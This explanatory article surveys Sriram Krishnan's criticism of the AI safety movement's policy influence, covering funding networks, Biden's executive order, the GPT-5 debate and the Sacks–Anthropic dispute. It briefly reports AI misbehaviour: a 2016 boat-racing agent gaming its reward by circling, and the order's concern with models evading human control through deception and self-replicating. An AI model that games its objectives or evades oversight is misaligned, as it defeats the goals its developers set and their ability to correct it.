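# Sriram Krishnan's criticism of the AI safety movement's influence on policy

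## Krishnan's role and the policy influence he objected to

Sriram Krishnan is an American technology executive and investor who served as the White House's senior policy adviser on artificial intelligence from January 2025 to June 2026. While in that post and afterward, he argued that groups warning of an AI catastrophe had too much influence on government policy and shared an outlook too narrow to justify it. Many of these groups receive money from donors in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement. Krishnan was helping to write the policy, unlike others in the technology industry who had made the same complaint.

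Krishnan studied in India and moved to the United States in 2007 to work for Microsoft, mostly on its Azure cloud service, according to Axios' *What to know about Sriram Krishnan, whose AI appointment sparked MAGA outrage*. He then held senior product jobs at Snap, Facebook, Yahoo and Twitter. In 2021 he became a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and he later opened its London office. Milken Institute's *Sriram Krishnan*, a speaker's biography, describes the office as focused on AI and crypto. He left the firm at the end of 2024. David Sacks, the investor President Trump had chosen as his "AI and crypto czar", recruited him to the White House, according to Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a critical profile. At the White House, Krishnan helped draft the AI Action Plan of July 2025. He summarised its aims as building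 the data centres and power supply that AI needs, keeping American models ahead, and getting the rest of the world to use American AI instead of Chinese. He also worked on the executive order that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws.

### The movement and the word "doomer"

The AI safety movement consists of the researchers, non-profits, funders and advocates who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including human extinction. Their central worry is that a system more capable than people might pursue aims its developers never intended and resist correction, and that nobody yet knows how to rule this out. Many also worry about misuse, such as an amateur using a model to help make a biological weapon. People in the field call the worst of these dangers "existential" or "catastrophic" risks, to distinguish them from harms such as biased hiring software or invasions of privacy.

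Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with limited money or effort. A large part of the movement came to rank preventing human extinction above most other causes, and to consider AI one of the main extinction risks. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, finance its biggest funder in this area, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. EA and AI safety overlap heavily but are distinct. Sella Nevo, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, told VentureBeat that until recently effective altruists were among the main groups working on AI safety, so anyone with a long career in the field had probably dealt with them. Lists of "EA links" should therefore be treated with caution, because they can be long even where the movement directed nobody.

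"Doomer" is a mostly pejorative word for someone who thinks AI may well cause a catastrophe. By early 2024, critics of the movement's influence on policy were using it. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* described a group of "new age ideologues" who believe AI will become conscious and wipe out humanity, although the usual argument does not depend on consciousness. The same article reported that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had asked guests at a forum for their "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability of such a disaster, and that Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, had put hers at 15 percent. The Revolving Door Project records that Krishnan used similar language at a summit in India in 2026, when he urged the European Union to be "less focused on governance and less focused on doomerism".

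### What the safety funders had in Washington

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) is the most detailed account of the network before Krishnan took office. It focused on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy effectively created in 2022. Horizon pays the salaries of technology fellows in government, which the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 permits. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. By October 2023 more than a dozen AI fellows were working in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Schumer's three chief allies on AI legislation, Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to require companies to get a licence to build advanced AI, had a fellow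 who came straight from OpenAI. Current and former fellows also worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State Departments.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursues no policy goals, does not screen applicants for their views on long-term risk and does not steer them to particular offices. However, Open Philanthropy, the programme's funder, had written in August 2022 that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it expected no particular worldview. Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy, while an aide said the fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which includes provisions on AI research.

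The placements are well documented, and they put people paid by one funder close to the drafting of bills. Politico did not identify any clause that a fellow wrote against a senator's wishes, or any vote that changed because of the placements. The complaint about disclosure is stronger because it doesn't need such proof. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, said the public should know where the fellows come from.

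In 2023, Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, co-author of the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, criticized the AI safety network's influence on policy. They wanted more regulation of existing harms such as bias and misinformation, and feared that talk of extinction would crowd it out. Raji called the network "so homogenous in their ideology". Krishnan made much the same charge of uniformity two years later, from the opposite side of the regulation debate.

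RAND is a stronger case. It received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy in April 2023 for work on AI risk and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million in October, the month in which President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, and its senior information scientist, Jeff Alstott, had both worked in Biden's White House and had well-known ties to EA. In a September 2024 letter to Matheny, Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), cited Politico's reporting and wrote that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts of the order, especially for Section 4, on safety and security. He added that the order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official had given Congress the month before it was signed. A RAND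 spokesperson had described only initial recommendations for some provisions.

Cruz was hostile to RAND, and most of his letter accuses it of helping the government to censor Americans. But both he and RAND say that RAND took part in the drafting, and they disagree only about how much. It is still unclear whether the money changed the result. Nevo told VentureBeat that advising policymakers is "literally what we do", and that the rules on protecting model weights (the trained parameters of a model) repeated promises that companies had already made to the White House. In April 2023 Alstott had circulated a plan for licensing advanced AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staffers. Six months later the order imposed reporting duties but no licences. Not everyone near the network wanted licences. Politico noted that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic,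 had publicly opposed them.

A third channel was Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Matheny founded and Open Philanthropy funded with $97 million between 2019 and 2021. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used government records to show that Matheny, once in the White House, brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET under the same 1970 law. Buchanan then played a leading part in restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested, later urged Trump to keep the restrictions. Buchanan responded that he had followed every ethics rule and reported only to the president and senior staff, and that Trump had hired AI experts under the same law. The newspaper conceded that donors often back people who already agree with them, which is probably the main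 difficulty with inferring influence from funding.

The evidence is thinnest for the summit on AI safety that the British government held at Bletchley Park at the start of November 2023. Politico had reported a few weeks earlier that researchers linked to EA "largely dominate" Britain's work on regulating advanced AI, but it gave no names or sums. The summit shows that a major government was willing to put catastrophic risk at the centre of a diplomatic meeting, but not who persuaded it to do so. The American message there was also broader than the movement's. When Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of "existential threats", she brought up misinformation and its danger to democracy. Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee letter quotes those remarks against her.

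### What the industry had

Krishnan's old firm was also gaining influence over the same years. In 2024, while he was a partner, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $2.5 million to a pro-Trump political committee and $12.5 million to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. (A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.) The firm also spent $1.8 million on federal lobbying that year and $1.49 million in the first part of 2025, according to disclosures to Congress reviewed in *a16z spends $1.49M in Washington lobbying, while rivals mostly sit out* (Alamalhodaei, 2025). The Revolving Door Project lists only $100,000 for 2024, on a few issues, so the two counts probably cover different filings.

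Sacks and Krishnan then moved from venture capital into the two White House posts devoted to AI, and Michael Kratsios, a former executive at the AI company Scale, took over the White House science office. Andreessen said in December 2024 that he was spending half his time at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida residence, helping with hiring and policy, according to the Revolving Door Project's profile. By February 2026, senior White House officials weighing a decision on AI regularly called his firm before any other outsider, according to current and former aides cited in Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026).

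The election money grew much larger after Krishnan took office. Andreessen Horowitz has given more than $115.5 million in the 2026 cycle, according to a New York Times count cited in Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor*. The Latin Times compares this with $102.9 million from George Soros. The firm's total covers cryptocurrency as well as AI. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a single set of national rules.

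Some of the $79 million came from Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic that favours stronger safeguards. In the costliest contest, a Democratic primary in New York, it outspent Leading the Future by about $15 million to $8.1 million, but its candidate, Alex Bores, lost. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, adds that Anthropic barred the use of its donations on elections, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million. The large technology companies remain well ahead in ordinary lobbying. In the first quarter of 2026, Meta spent $7.1 million, Anthropic $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

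These sums can't be compared directly, because a research grant buys something different from a campaign advertisement. Before 2025 the safety funders had put far more into think tanks than Andreessen Horowitz had into lobbying, while the firm's founders were giving heavily to election campaigns. From January 2025 people from the investors' side held the relevant offices. A critic who treats Buchanan's move from CSET to the White House as evidence of capture would have to say something similar about Krishnan's move from Andreessen Horowitz. In both cases the better defence is that the adviser's background was public and an elected president chose to listen to him.

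### The repeal of Biden's order

Trump rescinded the order within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025, as Andreessen and others in the industry had urged. The administration said it did so because the order had "established unnecessarily burdensome requirements for companies", Fortune (2025) reported. Krishnan emphasized different problems in July 2026, a few weeks after leaving government. On Law Disrupted's *Inside White House AI Policy*, a lawyer's podcast, he said that the Biden administration's AI work had "purely focused on existential risks", and that the rescinded order had made it very hard for allies to obtain American technology.

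The second claim does not fit the order's text. *Executive Order 14110* (Biden, 2023) told the State Department to expand its work with allies. It also proposed that cloud companies verify foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large model with potential for cyberattacks, but it did not propose refusing them service. The limits on chip exports, which did anger allied governments, came from separate rules.

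It is also wrong to call the order "purely focused on existential risks". Its eight principles included support for workers, civil rights, consumer protection, privacy and competition. It directed agencies to study job losses, ease visas for AI specialists, prevent discrimination by tenant-screening software and help small businesses. The words "existential" and "extinction" do not appear in it. In 2024, Cruz had attacked the order for almost the opposite reason, saying it was preoccupied with "amorphous" harms such as disinformation.

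Krishnan's claim is stronger if it is limited to Section 4 of the order, which RAND staff reportedly helped to write. Most of the order instructed government departments, but Section 4 contained its main direct demand on AI developers. Companies had to report their training plans, security measures and safety-test results for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The order defined the models of concern by dangers such as help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, powerful cyberattacks, and the evasion of human control through deception. Until official testing guidance existed, companies also had to report any tests of whether a model could replicate itself. The short provisions on evading human control and self-replication addressed loss of control, the movement's central fear. The other dangers in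 the section were mostly matters of national security, and in 2026 the Trump administration itself began asking for early access to models with advanced hacking abilities.

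## August to October 2025: the claim about near-term AGI and the dispute with Anthropic

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many users and commentators found it disappointing. In the weeks that followed, Krishnan wrote on X that the notion of "imminent AGI" had been a distraction, "harmful and now effectively proven wrong". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual work, though definitions vary. An online aggregator later presented the remark as part of a July 2026 interview, but critics were already responding to it in September 2025.

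The claim mattered because much of the safety movement's case for urgency depends on the possibility that AGI could arrive within a few years, leaving governments little time to prepare. If AGI is decades away, ordinary commercial questions can come first, and Krishnan put them first. Krishnan argued, in a post that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *AI #131 Part 2* in late August, that the United States should get as much of the world's AI use as possible onto American models and chips. He compared this to Windows and Intel's x86 processors. Developers build for the platform with the most users, and their work improves it, which attracts more developers. Mowshowitz, a blogger who shares the movement's worries, replied that developers can switch between AI models in minutes, so they are much less tied to any one platform. He also thought the argument assumed that AGI would not arrive while today's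 chips still mattered.

### Whether GPT-5 disproved "imminent AGI"

The disappointment had some basis. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that his company was confident it knew how to build AGI. By August he was saying that the term wasn't useful, as Goldman reported in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (2025). In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport also made a technical case for a slowdown. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had improved greatly through pretraining, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, but by 2025 bigger pretraining runs no longer seemed to bring comparable gains.

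Sacks made a different argument two days after the release, in a post reproduced in New Savanna's *David Sacks on the current state of AI* (2025). He wrote that the "Doomer narratives" had predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and soon become a superintelligence. Instead, he said, the leading models had similar scores and kept overtaking one another. This is decent evidence that no take-off had begun by August 2025, but weak evidence about a later one. The prediction was about what would happen once AI could do most AI research, and few people thought GPT-5 could.

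GPT-5 looked weak mainly in comparison with models that were only a few months old. OpenAI had released several strong systems since GPT-4, so users had already seen most of the improvement. The company had also designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run instead of making it much larger. The launch also went badly for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* listed a faulty system for choosing which version answered a question, tight usage limits and an unpopular change in the model's personality.

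Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* compared GPT-5 with GPT-4 instead, using figures from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of programming task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The horizon was nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4 and two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. It doubled about every 6.7 months in the 34 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and about every 6.1 months in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so on this measure progress had not slowed.

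The measure has limits. As Transformer noted, METR itself found that AI agents often wrote working code that people could not use without fixing it. A test of programming also can't settle whether AGI is close. But GPT-5 did not clearly break the trend, as it would have had to for Krishnan's "proven wrong" to hold.

The strength of his claim also depends on what he meant by "imminent". If he meant within a year or so, GPT-5 was reasonable evidence for his view, though very few people had forecast AGI that soon. The forecasts that mattered for policy had longer timelines. Anthropic's Jack Clark said at the end of August that very powerful AI was still on track to be buildable by the end of 2026. Gary Marcus, one of the best-known sceptics, thought AGI was 8 to 15 years away. Even Marcus's forecast would give a government good reason to prepare, and the reception of one model could not refute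 it.

GPT-5 probably did not change the administration's policy. The Financial Times reported that analysts thought Washington had turned to spreading American chips and models because it no longer considered AGI a risk. Mowshowitz objected in *GPT-5* that the administration had made market share its priority months earlier, and that its chip deal with the United Arab Emirates came before the model's release. The chronology supports him, and GPT-5 gave Krishnan and Sacks a new argument for a policy they already favored.

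The evidence from 2026 counts against the broad version of Krishnan's claim. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which METR had access to internal company data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. In November 2026, the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Digg reported that month that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, provisionally put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65 percent.

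Neither forecast comes from a neutral source, since the AI Futures Project belongs to the community whose judgement Krishnan distrusts and Legg works for a company that sells AI. The question also remains open among outside writers. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, pointed to a guest post he had published that September, in which Ramez Naam argued that runaway self-improvement was not imminent. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, defended limited scepticism about the more dramatic forecasts but wrote that dismissing them as the work of charlatans would be wrong.

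Krishnan himself said on Law Disrupted in July 2026 that AI was on an exponential path. That view is compatible with thinking AGI is far off, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single release had settled the question. The narrow reading of his claim has held up better, since even the most bullish of these forecasters still put AGI in the future more than a year after his post.

### Clark's essay and Sacks's accusation

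The dispute with Anthropic began with a speech that Clark gave at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley, and published on 13 October 2025 as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. He compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair, but he said that people who look closely at modern AI find "a real and mysterious creature".

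Clark argued that developers grow AI systems more than they design them, and so can't fully explain or predict what they do. Anthropic's newest model at the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sometimes acted as though it was aware of being a tool. He also recalled that in 2016, when he and Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI, they had trained a program to play a boat-racing game. It drove in circles, repeatedly setting the boat on fire, because hitting the same target over and over earned more points than finishing the race. Clark thought developers still had trouble specifying what they wanted, and AI had begun to write some of the code for its own successors. He added that his argument did not depend on whether AI was conscious.

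Clark's policy request was modest. He wanted AI companies to listen more to labour groups, religious leaders and the general public, and urged people to force the companies to publish information about AI's effects on jobs and mental health and about the behaviour of misaligned systems. He didn't ask for licences or for limits on who may build AI. A suspicious reader could still object to his prediction that there would "surely be some crisis" and his remark that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things".

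Sacks replied on X on 14 October that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He added that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025).

The phrases "regulatory capture" and "fear-mongering" are Sacks's, not Krishnan's. Krishnan shared one of Sacks's posts and added his own criticism of safety organisations on 15 October. Neither phrase appears in the parts of that criticism quoted by Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, and Mowshowitz, in *AI #138 Part 2*. Krishnan did accuse safety groups of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California. He was objecting to a movement acting on its beliefs, while Sacks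 accused a company of frightening people for commercial advantage.

Ben Horowitz of Krishnan's old firm had already used the phrase in early 2024, when he told Axios that parts of Biden's AI order, including its approach to open-source software, were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture", according to *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024). In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance similarly said that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

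Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He wrote on X that Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers, including many startups, and that working with them had changed its views on regulation. Anthropic now favoured simple federal transparency rules with a size threshold to protect small companies. He compared such rules to the labels on food and medicine. He warned that without them, a later backlash might bring the kind of restrictive regulation that had held back nuclear power.

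Others in the industry took sides. Roon, a pseudonymous employee of Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, wrote that the people at Anthropic were obviously sincere. Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder whose venture firm had invested in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys". Elon Musk, who runs the rival company xAI, endorsed Sacks.

Amodei responded on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), without naming Sacks. He pointed to a $200 million defence agreement, Anthropic's public praise for the AI Action Plan that Krishnan had helped to draft, and Vance's recent remarks about maximising AI's benefits and minimising its harms. He said it would make no sense for Anthropic to damage startups, because they were among its most important customers. Nolan reported that Sacks denied targeting Anthropic and said the company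 had chosen to present itself "as a foe of the Trump administration".

### Testing the capture charge

Regulatory capture happens when regulation comes to serve the firms it should control. The economist George Stigler put it in classic form when he wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". Fortune (2023) reported that the venture capitalist Bill Gurley quoted him that year while warning about AI regulation at a conference tied to the podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Capture is also a reasonable worry in state legislatures. Gizmodo, which was critical of Sacks, noted that technology companies had successfully lobbied for privacy laws they approved of in several states.

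Stigler's theory concerns who benefits from regulation, but Sacks accused Anthropic of a deliberate strategy. For his accusation to be true, Anthropic must want regulation for the advantage it brings, the rules must hurt its rivals more than they hurt Anthropic, and the company must have enough influence to obtain them.

The evidence on motive mostly favours Anthropic. In 2016, years before Anthropic existed, Clark and Amodei were already writing about AI systems that pursue the wrong goal. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, argued that nobody would publish an essay that sounded so strange to ordinary people unless they believed it. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) thought that the view of safety as merely a commercial tactic was convenient for people who want AI to develop faster.

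However, sincerity is not a complete defence. Marc Andreessen has applied to AI the economists' story of Baptists and bootleggers, in which Baptists supported Prohibition out of conviction and bootleggers supported it for profit. The same company could have both motives, and its staff might not notice how well their beliefs suit its interests.

SB 53, a California law of September 2025, is the best test of whether Anthropic wanted rules that burden rivals. Anthropic was the only major AI lab to back it. The law requires the largest developers to publish their procedures for managing catastrophic risks, provides for reports of serious safety incidents to the state, and protects whistleblowers. Amodei said that it exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million and that Anthropic proposed an early version of that exemption. Companies below that threshold still have some lighter duties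 if they train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but very few startups can afford to do that.

Compliance costs are the strongest part of the case for Sacks. Fortune (2023) quoted Andreessen as saying that big companies wanted "a government-protected cartel", with rules so demanding that an AI business would need "fleets of lawyers". Whatever large companies' motives, compliance costs do weigh less on them. A law that cost every company $2 million a year would take 20 percent of the revenue of a startup earning $10 million, but 0.4 percent for a company at the SB 53 threshold and about 0.03 percent for Anthropic, whose annual rate of revenue was $7 billion in October 2025. The exemption for companies below the threshold removes the burden from those that would feel it most, so a company trying to hurt startups would be unlikely to have proposed it.

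SB 53's duty to disclose is a small burden for a company that can afford to train a leading model, and OpenAI and Google had already published safety policies similar to Anthropic's. This weakens one possible defense of Sacks, which is that the law favored Anthropic over serious challengers, if not over small startups. On that argument, a serious challenger would soon pass $500 million in revenue, while Anthropic had little to change because it already published a safety policy voluntarily. Mowshowitz also reported that Sacks had praised SB 53 a week earlier as a good candidate for a national framework. If so, it is hard to see how Anthropic's support for the law could be evidence of capture.

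The more serious worry is that later rules could be much heavier. Clark said SB 53 would produce evidence for future federal regulation. By August 2026, Sacks was accusing Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that license drivers. Kahn (2026) answered in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Sacks could accept that and still say that established companies do best under such regulation.

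Anthropic's earlier conduct doesn't fit the charge well. The company asked for amendments that would substantially weaken SB 1047, a stronger California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and never formally endorsed it. A firm that wanted a barrier against competitors would have preferred the original bill.

Anthropic's opposition to a federal moratorium supports Sacks more. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed to block state AI laws for ten years, a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Anthropic lobbied against the proposal. Amodei said it would have stopped the states from acting without offering any federal rules, and that Anthropic would prefer a single national standard. Letting 50 states legislate does favour large companies, which can afford to follow 50 sets of rules. But it also exposes Anthropic to bills it dislikes, and Mowshowitz thought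 the company would oppose the vast majority of the states' bills. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, a margin far too large to credit to one company's lobbying.

The claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation is the weakest part of the accusation. SB 53 was the only state bill that Mowshowitz could recall Anthropic endorsing outright. Dean Ball, who had just left the White House, reviewed state AI legislation in August 2025 and found several dozen bills that would impose real regulation, not the often-cited 1,000. Some of the laws he criticised had nothing to do with AI safety, such as restrictions in Nevada and Illinois on the use of AI in mental health care. Ball accused lawmakers there of protecting licensed therapists from competition, which would be regulatory capture by therapists in Stigler's sense. He was much kinder about SB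 53 and a similar bill in New York, and praised the lawmakers behind both for "a measure of legislative restraint".

Export controls arguably support Sacks's case better than anything Anthropic did in the states. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic called strict controls crucial to American leadership. Limits on chip sales to China directly hold back Chinese developers, who compete with Anthropic and often give their models away. Still, the policy has a separate national security rationale, and Republican senators such as Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley support it. Amodei also said Anthropic had given up significant revenue by refusing to serve companies under Chinese control.

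### The countercharge against the investors

Sacks's critics made the same accusation against his side. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that a handful of associates of the investor Peter Thiel and executives from Andreessen Horowitz and Scale AI "literally occupy every key AI position" in the government, and were now lecturing others about regulatory capture. Sacks repeated his charge on 3 November on Andreessen Horowitz's podcast, with Andreessen and Horowitz taking part. The firm's summary, a16z's *David Sacks* (2025), promised to expose the "regulatory capture playbook" of certain AI companies.

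The countercharge is much stronger than the original on influence, because Sacks and Krishnan were part of the government, while Anthropic could only lobby it. A ban on state AI laws would also plainly benefit investors by saving money for the companies they own. But it would help the largest labs too, and it would not keep out new competitors, as regulatory capture is usually said to do. The critics' charge is about business interests preventing regulation, and supporting it requires evidence that officials acted for their former partners and not from conviction.

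There is little such evidence in Krishnan's case. Even the Revolving Door Project, which lists him among its "AI villains", says that his team at Andreessen Horowitz focused on social media and that the London office he led invested in blockchain and cryptocurrency companies. His former firm had a large stake in AI policy, but his opposition to state AI laws doesn't prove a corrupt motive any more than Clark's support for such a law does.

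## October 2025: Krishnan's case against AI safety organisations, and the replies

Krishnan set out his criticism most fully in a post on X about "AI safety lobbying" on 15 October 2025, the day after Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. He explained why he thought Sacks's accusation had made people so angry, then asked AI safety organisations about their staff, their funding and their contact with people who use AI. His tone was milder than Sacks's, and he wrote that these organisations had smart people, "including many friends", doing good technical work. Mowshowitz, who had called Sacks's claims lies, disagreed with much of Krishnan's post but answered his questions one by one and described the post as "a far better way to engage".

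### Why people were angry with Sacks

Krishnan gave three reasons for the reaction, including that the safety movement had been allied with the left and was now out of power. Nolan summarised Krishnan as arguing that the movement was angry about losing influence and credibility. Krishnan also referred to an "AI safety industrial complex".

The Biden administration listened to the movement, as RAND's part in the 2023 executive order shows. In a reply that Mowshowitz quoted, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the governance researcher who had mocked Sacks's accusation, conceded that AI safety groups had lobbied and had been influential, particularly on the previous administration. He added that some might say they had been too influential, and that researchers in AI ethics had made the same complaint.

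But Ó hÉigeartaigh disagreed with Krishnan about the cause of the anger. He said people objected because Sacks had accused Clark of deliberate scaremongering, which those who knew Clark knew was false. He also said the movement's members feared that AI companies were heading for a disaster that could kill or disempower everyone, not that they would lose office. They had the same fear when governments were listening to them, so lost influence can't explain it, though it might explain some of the bitterness in October 2025.

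Ó hÉigeartaigh also thought left against right was a poor way to describe the dispute. Republican senators had Horizon fellows in their offices, and Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI, is a Republican strategist. Steinhauser said in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that Sacks was hostile because the movement was growing and "people want to hold these companies accountable". Sacks, however, treated the dispute as partisan. When Scott Wiener, the Democratic state senator behind SB 53, defended Anthropic, Sacks said the two were working together "to impose the Left's vision of AI regulation", according to Transformer's *A deal not worth making*. Krishnan's account fits the movement's allies in government in 2023 better than it fits public opinion, on which Mowshowitz said polls showed almost no partisan split.

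### Whether uniform staff taint technical work

Krishnan's main criticism was that many safety organisations "lack epistemic humility on their biases", meaning they don't doubt their own judgement enough, and that their staff think too much alike. He said this "unfortunately taints their technical work". He asked how they could protect that work if the organisations themselves were filtering evidence, and added, "How many of your employees have p(doom) < 10%?"

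Mowshowitz partly agreed. He wrote that a lack of diversity affects which questions a group studies and how it presents the answers, and that the challenge was valid for advocacy and for forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. He did not think it should cast much doubt on technical results, and in his experience safety groups handled evidence far better than most.

A RAND experiment is a useful test of whether organisations filter out unwelcome evidence, because Open Philanthropy was funding RAND's work on biosecurity. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had teams plan an attack as if they were terrorists. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a language model. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. They tested 2023 models, so the result is weak evidence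 about later ones. But RAND published a finding that it would have had good reason to bury if it were filtering evidence in this way.

Mowshowitz also thought 10 percent was too low a threshold and would have asked about 50 percent instead. He considered it absurd to be nearly certain that building minds more capable than our own would turn out well, and wondered why anyone that confident would want to work at a safety organisation. He said that groups where everyone is above 90 percent need a plan for hearing other views.

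His first point is weaker than it looks, because a safety group with nobody who puts the chance of extinction below 10 percent may not have screened anyone out. People tend to work on the problems they think are serious. Such a group is still missing people who could share its purpose, since someone who puts the chance at 5 percent has ample reason to work on preventing extinction. Krishnan put his question only to the safety organisations, but AI companies have the opposite imbalance. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that month that the "vast majority" of his colleagues did not take extinction risk from AGI seriously, and that the company had difficulty hiring and keeping people who did.

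The field's publishing habits give his charge more support than its employees' p(doom) does. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes the field as a "parallel universe for knowledge creation", in which young researchers can train, find money and publish their own work without leaving the community. Part of the reason is speed. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, explained that someone expecting AGI within two years might feel there was no time for "standing around writing". But self-published work skips review by people who don't already share the author's assumptions, which is one of the ordinary checks on error. If the same community also trains and pays the author, a mistaken assumption could survive for a long time without anybody acting in bad faith.

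In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *The AI people have been right a lot*, a reader wrote that, as an outsider, they could not point to any particular breakthrough in alignment by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute or Redwood Research, two of the field's research groups. The reader also suspected that companies would do much of this work anyway because they need reliable products.

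### Who pays the forecasters, and how well they did

Krishnan asked why most people who forecast AI timelines get their money from organisations such as Open Philanthropy, and why they don't come from a broader base of engineers or "people from different walks of life". Mowshowitz pointed out that this combined two questions, who pays for forecasts and who makes them.

He largely agreed with the description of who pays for the work. He wrote that almost nobody else wants to fund such work and that he would welcome other funders. He thought the American government should have its own forecasting department, but it had instead cut the Office of Net Assessment, a Pentagon unit that studied long-term military trends. Krishnan's description of the field is well founded. Open Philanthropy has supported the forecasting site Metaculus, the Forecasting Research Institute and Epoch AI, which tracks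 trends in AI. If one donor pays for much of a field, researchers may avoid conclusions that would displease it, even if it never asks them to.

However, the donor has also paid people who disagree with it. According to Mowshowitz, Open Philanthropy gave $863,143 to Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist whom Krishnan had recommended as a corrective to the movement, to develop a test of how well AI can do AI research. It has also funded the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys people outside the movement, including "superforecasters", who have unusually good records of predicting world events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster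 2047. Those dates are far later than those that made the movement's case so urgent.

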